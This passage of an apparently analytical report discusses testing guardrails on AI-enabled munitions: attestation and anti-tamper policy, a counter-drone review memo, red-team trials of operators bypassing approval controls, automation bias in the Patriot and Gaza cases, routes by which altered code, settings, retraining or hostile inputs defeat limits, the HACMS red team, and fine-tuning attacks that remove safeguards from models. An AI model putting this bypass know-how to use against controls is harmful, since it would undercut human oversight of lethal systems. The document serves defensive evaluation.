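| 4 | Envelope that detects tampering and reacts to it, and defences against deliberately induced faults | Digital signature | Login with more than one factor |

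At Level 2, someone has to notice the broken seal, and a crew loading munitions in the dark may miss it. At Levels 3 and 4, the module erases its keys when it detects an intrusion, and the munition can then no longer answer a challenge. The detector usually needs power, so a munition stored for ten years needs a battery that lasts as long. If extreme cold or a hard knock triggers the detector, the army loses a working weapon. Soldiers once raised the same objection to extra safety switches on warheads.

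Accredited laboratories test the cryptographic modules, and a joint US and Canadian programme certifies them. Keyfactor, which sells key-management software, advises customers on its page *FIPS 140-3* to match the certificate to the exact software version in use, not only to the product family. NIST planned to move certificates issued under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list after September 21, 2026, and agencies should not buy from that list.

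A certificate covers the cryptographic module but not the rest of the munition. A Level 4 chip could be intact while the fire-control computer beside it runs altered software that the chip has no record of. Someone could also move a genuine chip into a different munition. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealed chips that could prove claims to foreign inspectors. They call ensuring that nobody swaps such a chip out of a drone during a conflict "a very difficult problem". NIST acknowledges in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Its main aim is to make an attack not worth the effort. That is harder to achieve for a weapon, because an enemy who learns to open one captured munition may be able to use the method on thousands.

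The Pentagon's anti-tamper policy addresses a different threat, typically a foreign engineer who wants to copy a missile or find its weaknesses. The Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), protects "critical program information", broadly the technology that gives US weapons their advantage, and puts the Secretary of the Air Force in charge of anti-tamper work across the department. The department's *What Is Anti Tamper* lists four approaches: deter, impede, detect and respond. According to *Anti-Tamper* on AcqNotes, an unofficial guide to defence procurement, the measures protect systems that the United States develops with partners, sells abroad or no longer controls.

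A programme manager listing critical information could easily leave out the number 95 in a settings file, because it is not a secret worth copying. There are grounds for including it, however. *DoD Anti-Taper Executive Agent* (2024), a notice from the Air & Space Forces Association, states that the anti-tamper office's mission is also to "stop the alteration of system capabilities". Older Pentagon slides, *PPP Tutorial Presentation*, describe a separate instruction, 5200.44, against the subversion of "mission critical functions". That instruction would cover a guardrail if officials classed it as mission-critical, but a commander may see it as an obstacle to the mission. GAO reported in 2008 that managers drawing up such lists struggled to identify which technologies were critical.

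### Who holds the keys

A thief who copies the testers' private key can sign software that every munition in the stock will accept, whereas tampering with a single munition compromises only that one. The army can reduce this risk by requiring two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the test organisation, so that neither can install a new version alone. It can also cancel a stolen key, but it must then get the cancellation to every depot and launcher, including those with no network connection.

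The registry of public keys needs the same protection. If the manufacturer alone maintains it, a dishonest employee could register a chip that reports the tested value regardless of what software the munition is running. The army itself can also sign a version with looser limits. Its inspectors would find a valid signature and a matching hash, because the new version would be the official one.

### Checks after launch

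In attestation, an outside verifier sends a question and the system answers it. A munition cannot do this in flight without a radio link, which it may lack because the enemy is jamming it or because the army does not want transmissions to reveal its position. The last outside check then takes place on the launcher, perhaps six hours before the munition dives. In that time a fault or an intruder could change the program in working memory and leave the stored files intact. Even a radio link might not reveal the change, because the security chip would sign the value it recorded at start-up.

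Designers can add a small separate processor that hashes the guardrail's program in working memory during the munition's flight and disables the fuze if the hash changes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 200 megabytes of code takes 0.2 seconds and hashing 14 gigabytes of model weights takes 14 seconds. This check works for code and weights, which should stay constant, but not for the munition's estimated position or its list of approved targets, which are meant to change.

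After a successful check, the launcher can also issue a signed permit, valid only for the authorised period, without which the fuze will not arm. A munition that failed the check, or never had one, could not attack. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar expiry for AI chips, which would stop working unless their owners installed an update every few months. The drawback of permits is that a cut-off unit with a broken launcher computer cannot use its munitions.

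A reusable drone can repeat attestation when it lands. A munition destroys its chip along with the target, so investigators have only the launcher's copy of its last attestation response. Attestation also cannot rule out a swapped chip, and finding one may require taking the munition apart, which the army can do to a random sample. If technicians dismantle 300 randomly chosen munitions and find no swapped chips, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the stock has one.

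### When to test again

A new hash shows that something has changed, but the change may not matter. Conversely, a munition can need new tests although its hash is the same as before. Directive 3000.09 requires testing after any change that follows the initial operational trials, and it would be wasteful to repeat 30,000 dives because a programmer corrected a spelling mistake. Testers can decide what to repeat by working out which guardrail the change could affect:

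| Change | New hash? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in a maintenance menu | Yes | A check that the guardrail's own files are identical |
| Different confidence threshold | Yes, if the hash covers settings | Limit C, recalculated from the model's recorded estimates |
| New model weights | Yes | Limit C in every class and condition |
| New tracking software | Yes | Limit B, because an approval could jump to another truck |
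| Heavier battery | No | Braking trials for Limit A |
| Use over a town instead of open desert | No | Limit C in the new conditions |

New weights require the most retesting. Testers can save some work by running the old and new models on the same recorded scenes, because the new model's error rate cannot exceed the old model's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. If they agree on all of 3,000 independent ambulance scenes, the disagreement rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The new model then misses at most 0.9 percent of ambulances if the old one missed at most 0.8 percent, which is within Limit C. Combining the two bounds again lowers the confidence to about 90 percent.

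A retrained model will probably disagree with its predecessor on some of the old scenes, and people then have to review each disagreement. The old scenes may also not reveal a weakness that the retraining introduced, and even routine retraining can remove a learned guardrail. The comparison is therefore a good way to find updates that need a full test, but it is weaker evidence that an update doesn't need one.

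### The counter-drone memo

For American counter-drone weapons, whether a change is significant now determines whether a repeat safety review is allowed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo restricting these reviews on September 28, 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reprint the Pentagon's announcement, reports that a service may not review a system again if its "configuration" and use are unchanged, except after a material change that brings a new risk.

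The announcement does not define "configuration", and much depends on what it means. If it means the exact set of files and settings that testers hashed, a new model version is a new configuration and reviewers are free to examine it. If it means the hardware and the product name, a supplier could replace the model every month without leaving the approved configuration. The second half of the rule is a problem under either definition, because reviewers need a new risk to justify a review, but with an AI model the review is often how anyone would discover the risk. For example, an update that makes a recogniser mistake more birds for drones looks routine until someone tests it.

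The published accounts of the memo do not name an official who decides whether a change is material. The supplier knows best what it changed, but has a commercial reason to call the change minor. The services' safety reviewers are more independent. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, will keep the shared hazard assessments and approved mitigations. The task force would be well placed to compare versions, but its job is to get these weapons into use, and its spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". It is to coordinate the reviews with the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, a post that Hegseth ordered in a memo, as Williams (2026) reported in July in *Under new management*.

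The memo gives officials an incentive to decide that a model update is "not material". Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The published summaries mention no similar paperwork for an official who decides that a model update needs no review. Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated November 5, but the changes that Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* concern the handling of legal reviews and leave this question open.

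Hegseth has a reasonable case for speed, since drones have repeatedly flown over US bases. The announcement states that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. But a review can be quick. In the Army article *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*, Harris (2026) reports that Army testers completed a safety confirmation for one counter-drone system in five days in April 2026. The confirmation was for an overseas demonstration, so it probably involved less than a full review, but a five-day check would fit between monthly model updates.

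Counter-drone systems get some outside scrutiny. Under an agreement that five federal departments announced on November 9, the Federal Aviation Administration takes part in safety risk assessments of proposed systems, according to Airforce Technology's *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*. The FAA focuses on civilian air traffic, however, and may not see every software update. In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how the military services are implementing Joint Interagency Task Force 401 policy, which covers the testing of these systems (*Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026), but the announcement predates the memo.

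The Pentagon could settle most of this by treating any new hash of the model weights or the fixed settings as a material change by default, until the test organisation, not the supplier, had compared the two versions and signed a statement that the difference creates no new risk. Hegseth already requires a signature from officials who say no. If each approval also had a signature and both hashes on file, investigators of a later accident could establish who approved the version that was flying and what evidence they had.

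## Testing whether operators can defeat a guardrail

Limit B lets a munition dive only at a target the operator has approved. Attestation can show that the munition still has the approval check for this limit, but not how operators use it. They can defeat the check in two ways.

Some operators bypass the control. For example, two operators share a login so that each can take a break, or a crew switches to automatic firing during an alert and leaves it on for the rest of the week. Others use the control as designed but approve everything, so the log shows a valid approval for each strike although nobody looked at the target. An army needs a separate trial for each kind of failure, because better passwords do not prevent careless approvals, and an attentive operator may still share a password.

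### Trying to get round the controls

For the first trial, testers list every control that stands between the AI model's proposal and the attack. They recruit people who have worked with the system for months and know its shortcuts, and give them an exercise that they will probably lose if they obey every control. The users then try to complete the mission without satisfying each control in turn. The munition carries no warhead, and a supervisor records what happens. For Limit B, the list might include:

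| Control | Situation in the trial | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal login | One operator short on a long shift | Someone approves a target under another person's name |
| Separate approval for each target | More proposals than the crew can review | One action approves several targets |
| Return to manual mode | Shift change after an alert | The weapon stays in automatic mode |
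| Approval expires after 60 seconds | The target reappears after the approval lapses | The munition dives on the old approval |
| Log | Supervisors ask who did what | An attempt left no record |

Testers should note whether each control held, whether the log recorded any successful bypass, and how much time and how many people the bypass took. A bypass that one tired person can manage in ten seconds will happen in many units, while one that takes two people an hour with tools will be rare. Unlogged bypasses are the most serious, because commanders will not know there is a problem to correct.

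With a fixed list of workarounds, test organisations can compare results and repeat the same attempts on each new version. But the list contains only workarounds that people have already thought of, so a red team should also look for others without using the list.

Some habits that defeat a guardrail take weeks to form, and few crews will leave a weapon in automatic mode with a supervisor watching. Testers therefore also need logs from ordinary exercises, which they can check for automatic mode when orders called for manual and for one login in use at two stations at once. If the logs of 30 randomly chosen units showed neither sign, testers could conclude only that fewer than about one unit in ten has these habits.

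Operators can also remove a control by accident. In 2003, after US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British aircraft, the Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An April 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, draws on a later study of the system to describe what happened next. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. Testers can catch this kind of misunderstanding by asking operators to predict, before each command, what the weapon will do.

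### Planting wrong targets

In the second trial, operators review proposed targets at their usual stations, for as long as a real shift and with the radio traffic and other duties they would have in combat. Testers mix in wrong proposals, such as an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier. A careful operator must be able to spot each mistake from the information on the screen, because otherwise the trial measures the sensors or luck. The operators know that some proposals may be wrong, but not how many.

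The main score is the share of planted mistakes that operators reject. As with Limit C, testers also have to count the correct proposals that operators reject.

An operator who rejects all 20 planted mistakes could still miss up to about 14 percent of mistakes, by the same calculation that sets the number of test dives (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). For Limit B, operators had to reject at least 95 percent of planted mistakes, with 95 percent confidence. Showing this takes 59 planted mistakes without a miss, or 93 with one miss. If one proposal in ten is a planted mistake, 59 mistakes require 590 proposals, or nearly ten hours of work at one minute each. As with the test dives, the trial would have to be longer for good operators to pass it reliably.

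Testers can spread the work over several operators, but a good average score can then hide an operator who approves everything. Commanders also need each operator's score so they can identify anyone who needs retraining or a different job.

The share of planted mistakes also affects the result, because people tend to stop looking for something they hardly ever see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. The review found that people made significantly more such errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators who do well with one mistake in ten may therefore do much worse in a war where the system errs once in 500 proposals. A trial at that rate would need 29,500 proposals to include 59 mistakes.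 Fifty operators could review them in about ten hours each, but each would see only one or two mistakes, too few to judge individual operators.

Time per decision is harder to score, because an expert may recognise a tank in three seconds. Testers can measure how long a careful check takes, in which the operator opens the image, compares it with the map and looks for civilians. If that takes 25 seconds, an operator who approves after four seconds probably did not do the check.

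To measure the effect of workload, testers can repeat the session at 10, 30 and 60 proposals an hour. If operators reject 97 percent of planted mistakes at 30 an hour and 80 percent at 60, the army has a reason to approve the system for at most 30 an hour. The software can enforce that limit by queuing further proposals.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The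 Tornado's reply equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that its own crew could not see.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired in accordance with the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that they had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". Nobody bypassed a control, and the human decision worked as its designers intended, but it did not stop the attack.

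The F/A-18 was the second friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in the war, and its pilot also died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews both cases. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, which examined the shootings at the request of the commander of Fort Bliss. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them (18 percent) were friendly aircraft. This rate per engagement is closer to what a trial of approvals measures than the rate per coalition flight, which was two in roughly 41,000. However, 11 engagements are too few for a precise figure.

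Hawley traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but this information never reached operator training. Crews practised fixed routines and believed that mastering them made them ready for combat. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports, quoting an Army briefing, that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

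The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic. That procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among thousands of friendly flights. The board called for more operator control. It also recommended training with complex scenarios that contain "unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). Planted mistakes provide such surprises.

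These cases are strong evidence that a human decision can fail even when everyone follows the rules, but they do not show how much automation bias contributed. The Tornado's faulty equipment, the software's overly broad criteria and the battery's missing communications gear also contributed, and CNAS (2017) attributes the shootings to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". A more sceptical crew seeing the same screen might also have fired. The emphasis on quick reactions also had benefits. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

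Sources disagree about how long the operator had to decide in the Tornado case. Americans for Responsible Innovation says less than ten seconds, while the Ministry of Defence says one minute. The ministry's figure is safer to rely on because the British inquiry had witness statements from both Britain and the United States. The difference matters for design, because a delay of a few seconds that is acceptable for a crew with a minute may be too long for a crew with ten seconds.

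### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had supposedly completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

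Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among those with moderate experience and 16 percent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, while more extensive familiarity seems to make them less willing. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had identified none correctly. Some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not always an error.

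In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Describing the adviser as extensively tested nearly doubled the cadets' likelihood of changing their answer but made almost no difference to the civilians.

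This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, although they did not test the cause. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were also volunteers who had never commanded troops, and they faced no real danger. Their estimated miss rate of 8.3 percent would still exceed the 5 percent maximum for Limit B, although the uncertainty range, 4.4 to 12.1 percent, includes 5 percent.

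Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier AI rounds, and treat this as aversion to algorithms. The figure is probably too high, because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Excessive distrust is still a danger. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

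In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The operator approving the munition's strike sees the AI model's proposal first and may never form an independent view, so the results may understate how often operators would go along with a wrong proposal.

### Reported review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about hasty approvals concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that analysed intelligence to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. The Israeli military denied in April 2024 that it used AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds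 "likely incorrect", citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

If commanders accept a known error rate, reviewers who follow orders will approve wrong targets however long they look, and retraining the reviewers would not help. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites Dorsey's estimate that about 90 percent of the targets identified were legitimate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 entries would be wrong. Reviewers who catch all 20 planted errors in a test could still miss 14 percent of mistakes, and at that rate they would approve about 500 of the wrong entries.

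Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of when each reviewer opened and approved a target. The number of targets is weak evidence on its own because the number of reviewers is not public. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits its systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. At that rate, twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day would have about 14 minutes for each target, while two would have less than a minute and a half.

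### From approval to monitoring

The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates each action, and says that in future AI is expected to initiate actions while humans monitor it. According to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the effects of their operations. The text is not public, and the quoted passages do not make clear whether "actions" means only attacks or also includes, for example, sending a drone to take another look.

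When the operator's role changes from approving attacks to monitoring them, the munition dives unless the operator intervenes, so a distracted operator or a jammed radio link no longer prevents the attack.

Suppose that five munitions each find a target at the same moment, a dive takes 12 seconds, and the operator needs eight seconds to check a target. If the operator must approve each strike, the munitions wait 40 seconds while the operator checks all five targets. If the operator only monitors the strikes, the operator can check one target before it is hit, and the other four munitions strike unchecked targets. The military argument for monitoring is that a target could escape during those 40 seconds, which can be decisive when the targets are incoming missiles.

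The trial has to change too. Testers would plant wrong attacks that are already under way and count those that operators stop while a stop command still works. The trial would also need long periods in which nothing goes wrong, because operators now have to notice a rare event. Kahn and colleagues' experiment offers little guidance here, since it tested whether people follow bad advice and could not test whether they fail to act when no system prompts them.

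Limit B would no longer make sense as written, because dives would no longer require approval. The army would need a new requirement, such as "operators shall stop at least 95 percent of wrong attacks". The munition would also become an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and would need the senior reviews unless an exemption applied.

### Delays, second approvals and logs

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond faster would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that the benefit of more time levels off after about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers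 in automated cars, so the figures may not apply to someone judging whether a truck is a lawful target.

The Tornado case supports the general idea. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew fired in self-defence, so the proposed exemption might well have covered the launch.

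How much a delay hampers an operator depends on the target. Five seconds make no difference to an attack on a parked truck, but a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres in that time. Operators may also wait for the button to become active without using the delay to check the target. Testers can check for this by repeating the planted-target trial with delays of zero, five and 15 seconds and comparing the rejection rates.

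The order of steps in the two experiments suggests another option. The software could show the operator the camera image without the AI model's label, ask what the image shows, and then reveal the model's proposal. This makes the operator judge the image independently but takes more time, so it suits planned strikes better than sudden ones.

If two people must approve each attack and each misses one mistake in ten, the pair could miss as few as one in 100 or almost as many as one person alone, depending, as with paired safety devices, on whether their errors are independent. Both may trust the same wrong label, or a junior officer may defer to a senior one who has already approved. Designers can reduce the problem by hiding each decision until both are final. Testers should score each pair together, because estimates based on individual scores would be too optimistic. Requiring a second approval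 also blocks more lawful attacks. If each person wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct proposals, the pair rejects up to 19 percent. The army also needs twice as many reviewers, and one casualty or broken radio link can stop the unit from firing.

An audit log lets supervisors find a bad approval, though it does not prevent one. It should record the proposal, the information on the operator's screen, the time of each step, every mode change and the login used. It also has to be protected from tampering by operators, for instance by having the station send signed copies to another unit. In combat, jamming may delay those copies, and a captured log could show an enemy how the unit chooses its targets.

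Logs can also make operators behave worse. If officers investigate every missed enemy vehicle but rarely examine approvals, operators will learn that approving is safer for them. A four-second approval looks like the operator's fault even when a commander assigned that operator 60 targets an hour. Recording the workload and the orders in force with each decision would let investigators see who set the pace.

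## Testing whether software changes can defeat a guardrail

An operator who follows every rule can still launch a munition whose limits no longer work if somebody has changed the software. Attestation reveals changes to the files it covers, but testers also have to find out whether an attacker can make a change that it misses or get an altered version into the official release.

### Five routes and their tests

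Software can defeat a limit by five main routes:

| Route | Access needed | Main defence | Test | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered code | Write access to the munition or to the supplier's build system | Signatures that the munition checks when it starts | Testers try to introduce a harmless marked version at each step from programmer to launcher | No munition runs the marked version, and a log records each attempt |
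| Altered settings | A maintenance login or control of the mission file | Settings inside the hash, and fixed ranges in the tested program | Testers with a valid login submit values outside the approved range | The munition rejects every such value and records who sent it |
| Retraining | A copy of the model's weights, training data and computing power | Signatures on the weights, and limits outside the model | Testers retrain a copy within a stated budget, then try to load it | The munition refuses the copy. If the army relies on the model alone, the copy must also still meet Limit C |
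| Hostile inputs | A way to put something in front of the camera or to transmit to the munition | Input checks, and limits outside the model | An adversarial team works for a stated time | Limits A and B hold in every trial, and Limit C stays within its threshold |
| Another program with write access | Control of a program on the same computer | Isolation between programs | Testers receive control of the neighbouring program | They cannot change or delay the guardrail |

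Whether a munition passes must depend on what it does. If testers report "no serious vulnerabilities", the army still doesn't know whether the munition can leave its box. A munition can pass Limit A even if testers crash its camera program, as long as it then stays inside the box.

Hostile inputs require the least access, since an enemy can paint a vehicle without touching the munition. Random trials measure these attacks poorly. Loading a retrained model into the army's own munitions is much harder, because the attacker also needs a signing key or a way around the signature check.

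Attackers may already have valid credentials. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, a former Pentagon cyber official points to Chinese campaigns such as Volt Typhoon, which have used stolen credentials. She warns that such attackers could target both AI systems inside the Pentagon and the companies that train them. Testers of the settings should therefore have a working login, and tests of the code should start inside the supplier's network. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Pentagon instruction in force since September, requires adversarial security testing of source code repositories and of the automated systems that build and release software.

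The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February, sets the general rules for such tests. Testers must be independent of the developers, and their work includes evaluating attempts to "circumvent or defeat" a system's security features. The rules apply again when a fielded system undergoes certain changes. These requirements are sensible, but the system's or mission's owner defines the conditions of the attempts, and an owner who needs the weapon soon has a reason to choose conditions under which those features will hold.

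### The attacker's budget

Testers can state the conditions as the attackers' access, time and computing power. For the confidence threshold in the munition's settings, a useful result might read: "Two engineers with a maintenance login, the full documentation and three spare munitions could not change the threshold in six weeks." An army can compare these resources with those of the attackers it expects, from a bored technician, who has less, to a hostile state's laboratory, which has much more.

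Testers should report the least access and resources with which an attack succeeded and the most with which one failed, so that the army knows how the guardrail performs between the extremes. Describing the threshold only as "tamper-resistant" gives the army almost no useful information, because every guardrail resists an attacker with five minutes and no access, and none resists an attacker who can replace the munition's computer and retrain its model from scratch.

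Studies of language models often report an attack's budget as a number of fine-tuning steps, which can be misleading because steps vary in size. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and in each step a program reads a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights. Five hundred steps with eight examples of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) use about 2 million tokens, while 500 steps with 64 examples of 2,048 tokens use about 66 million. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which compares earlier attacks, warns that models, data and batch sizes vary from study to study. Its comparison lists the length of the full runs, not how much fine-tuning a successful attack needed, so if a safeguard fails in a 1,000-step run, a reader cannot tell whether it lasted for 20 steps or 900.

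A test result based on an attacker's budget also becomes less reassuring with age. Suppose $100,000 of computing cannot remove a guardrail, and the price of computing halves every two years. After the system has been in storage for ten years, the same computing will cost about $3,100, and attackers will probably have found better methods. The army could put an expiry date on the result and repeat the test.

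The attackers' skill is harder to quantify. One check is to have the same team attack an unprotected version first. If the team fails there too, its failure against the protected version is weak evidence that the protection works.

### HACMS: attacks on a verified helicopter

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran such a comparison in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. From 2012 to 2017, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and their partners used formal verification to rebuild the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself.

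Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team of professional penetration testers had all the design documents, source code and finished programs. The team first attacked the original software, defeating the quadcopter in several ways with little difficulty and breaking into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in other companies' components.

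The engineers then put the helicopter's communications and mission software on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Mathematicians had proved that seL4 keeps programs in separate partitions and lets them communicate only through channels that the designers specify. The engineers rewrote the critical parts of the software in a programming language that rules out common memory errors. They left older software for the camera and the data recorder in separate partitions, and the red team could start its attacks from those partitions.

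DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera partition, but it could not get out of that partition or disrupt the other systems. It failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team's assessments found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

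This is strong evidence about another program with write access, because the attackers knew the design, started inside the aircraft and had already beaten its predecessor. The attackers' budget is also unusually clear, although DARPA's account omits how many people took part and how much computing power they used.

The helicopter also carried a version of Limit A. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes a geofence, a rectangular boundary enforced by the mission computer. The computer rejects any uploaded route that crosses the boundary, and in flight it checks position and velocity and orders the helicopter to circle if a crossing is imminent. For the final demonstration in February 2017, Boeing imitated a supplier's sabotage by altering the camera software to draw the helicopter towards a mountain just outside the boundary. Cofer and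 colleagues report that the geofence defeated the attack. Boeing wrote both the attack and much of the defence, so the demonstration shows that the geofence worked as designed, but it is weaker evidence than the red team's six weeks of free attempts.

The proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware, and Rockwell Collins excludes attacks that exploit hardware defects. The proof of the kernel also does not cover drivers, the programs that operate devices such as radios. Drivers caused the project's worst delays, and a faulty communication driver eventually made the quadcopter fail. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such a proof, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from outside contact. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring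 when either is used alone.

The lack of any successful attack during the flight test is better evidence than DARPA's willingness to risk the lives of two pilots, which DARPA presents as a sign of confidence. Rockwell Collins explains that a safety pilot could disable and override the autonomous system, which kept the flight safe whatever happened to the software.

The biggest gap for guardrails is that Cofer and colleagues assume an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they consider it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user does with a military drone. The HACMS team was keeping outsiders from taking control, but Limit B also has to restrain the people who legitimately have it. Cofer and colleagues add that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also exclude jamming,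 although a drone can have orders for what to do when it loses its link.

Isolation also doesn't make a program's output correct. On the quadcopter, the camera partition could send the rest of the system only boxes marking where it had found objects of a chosen colour, but an attacker inside the partition could presumably have sent false boxes. If the munition's target recogniser ran in such a partition, an attacker who took it over could not alter the geofence or forge an operator's approval, so Limits A and B could still hold. But the attacker could relabel an ambulance as a truck, and Limit C would fail.

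In another test, attackers crashed the quadcopter's camera partition. The rest of the aircraft kept working, and the operator restarted the camera within seconds. A munition might have no time for a restart, so its designers should make it abort whenever the recogniser stops responding.

### Tamper-resistant safeguards for AI models

Engineers can isolate a geofence because it is a separate program, but a learned guardrail is stored in the same weights as the rest of the model, and anyone who holds those weights can train the model further. Inspectors cannot read the effect of that training directly from the weights. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that methods for translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

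Most of the public research concerns open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights. Researchers usually test whether fine-tuning can make a model give information it was trained to withhold, for example about dangerous biology. These tests are only indirect evidence about weapons, but Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI systems. Retraining an image recogniser to ignore one class of object may even be easier than fine-tuning a language model in this way, because engineers routinely retrain recognisers to change the classes they report.

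In 2024 researchers proposed training methods meant to keep a safeguard working when an attacker fine-tuned the model. Other researchers soon questioned whether these methods had been tested rigorously enough. The dispute established that a defence needs to be tested by people trying to break it, using settings its inventors did not choose.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), developers filtered much of the dangerous material out of the models' original training data. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take more work than reversing a trained refusal. The models appeared to withstand more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. This result is promising, but differences between the studies make the comparison rough.

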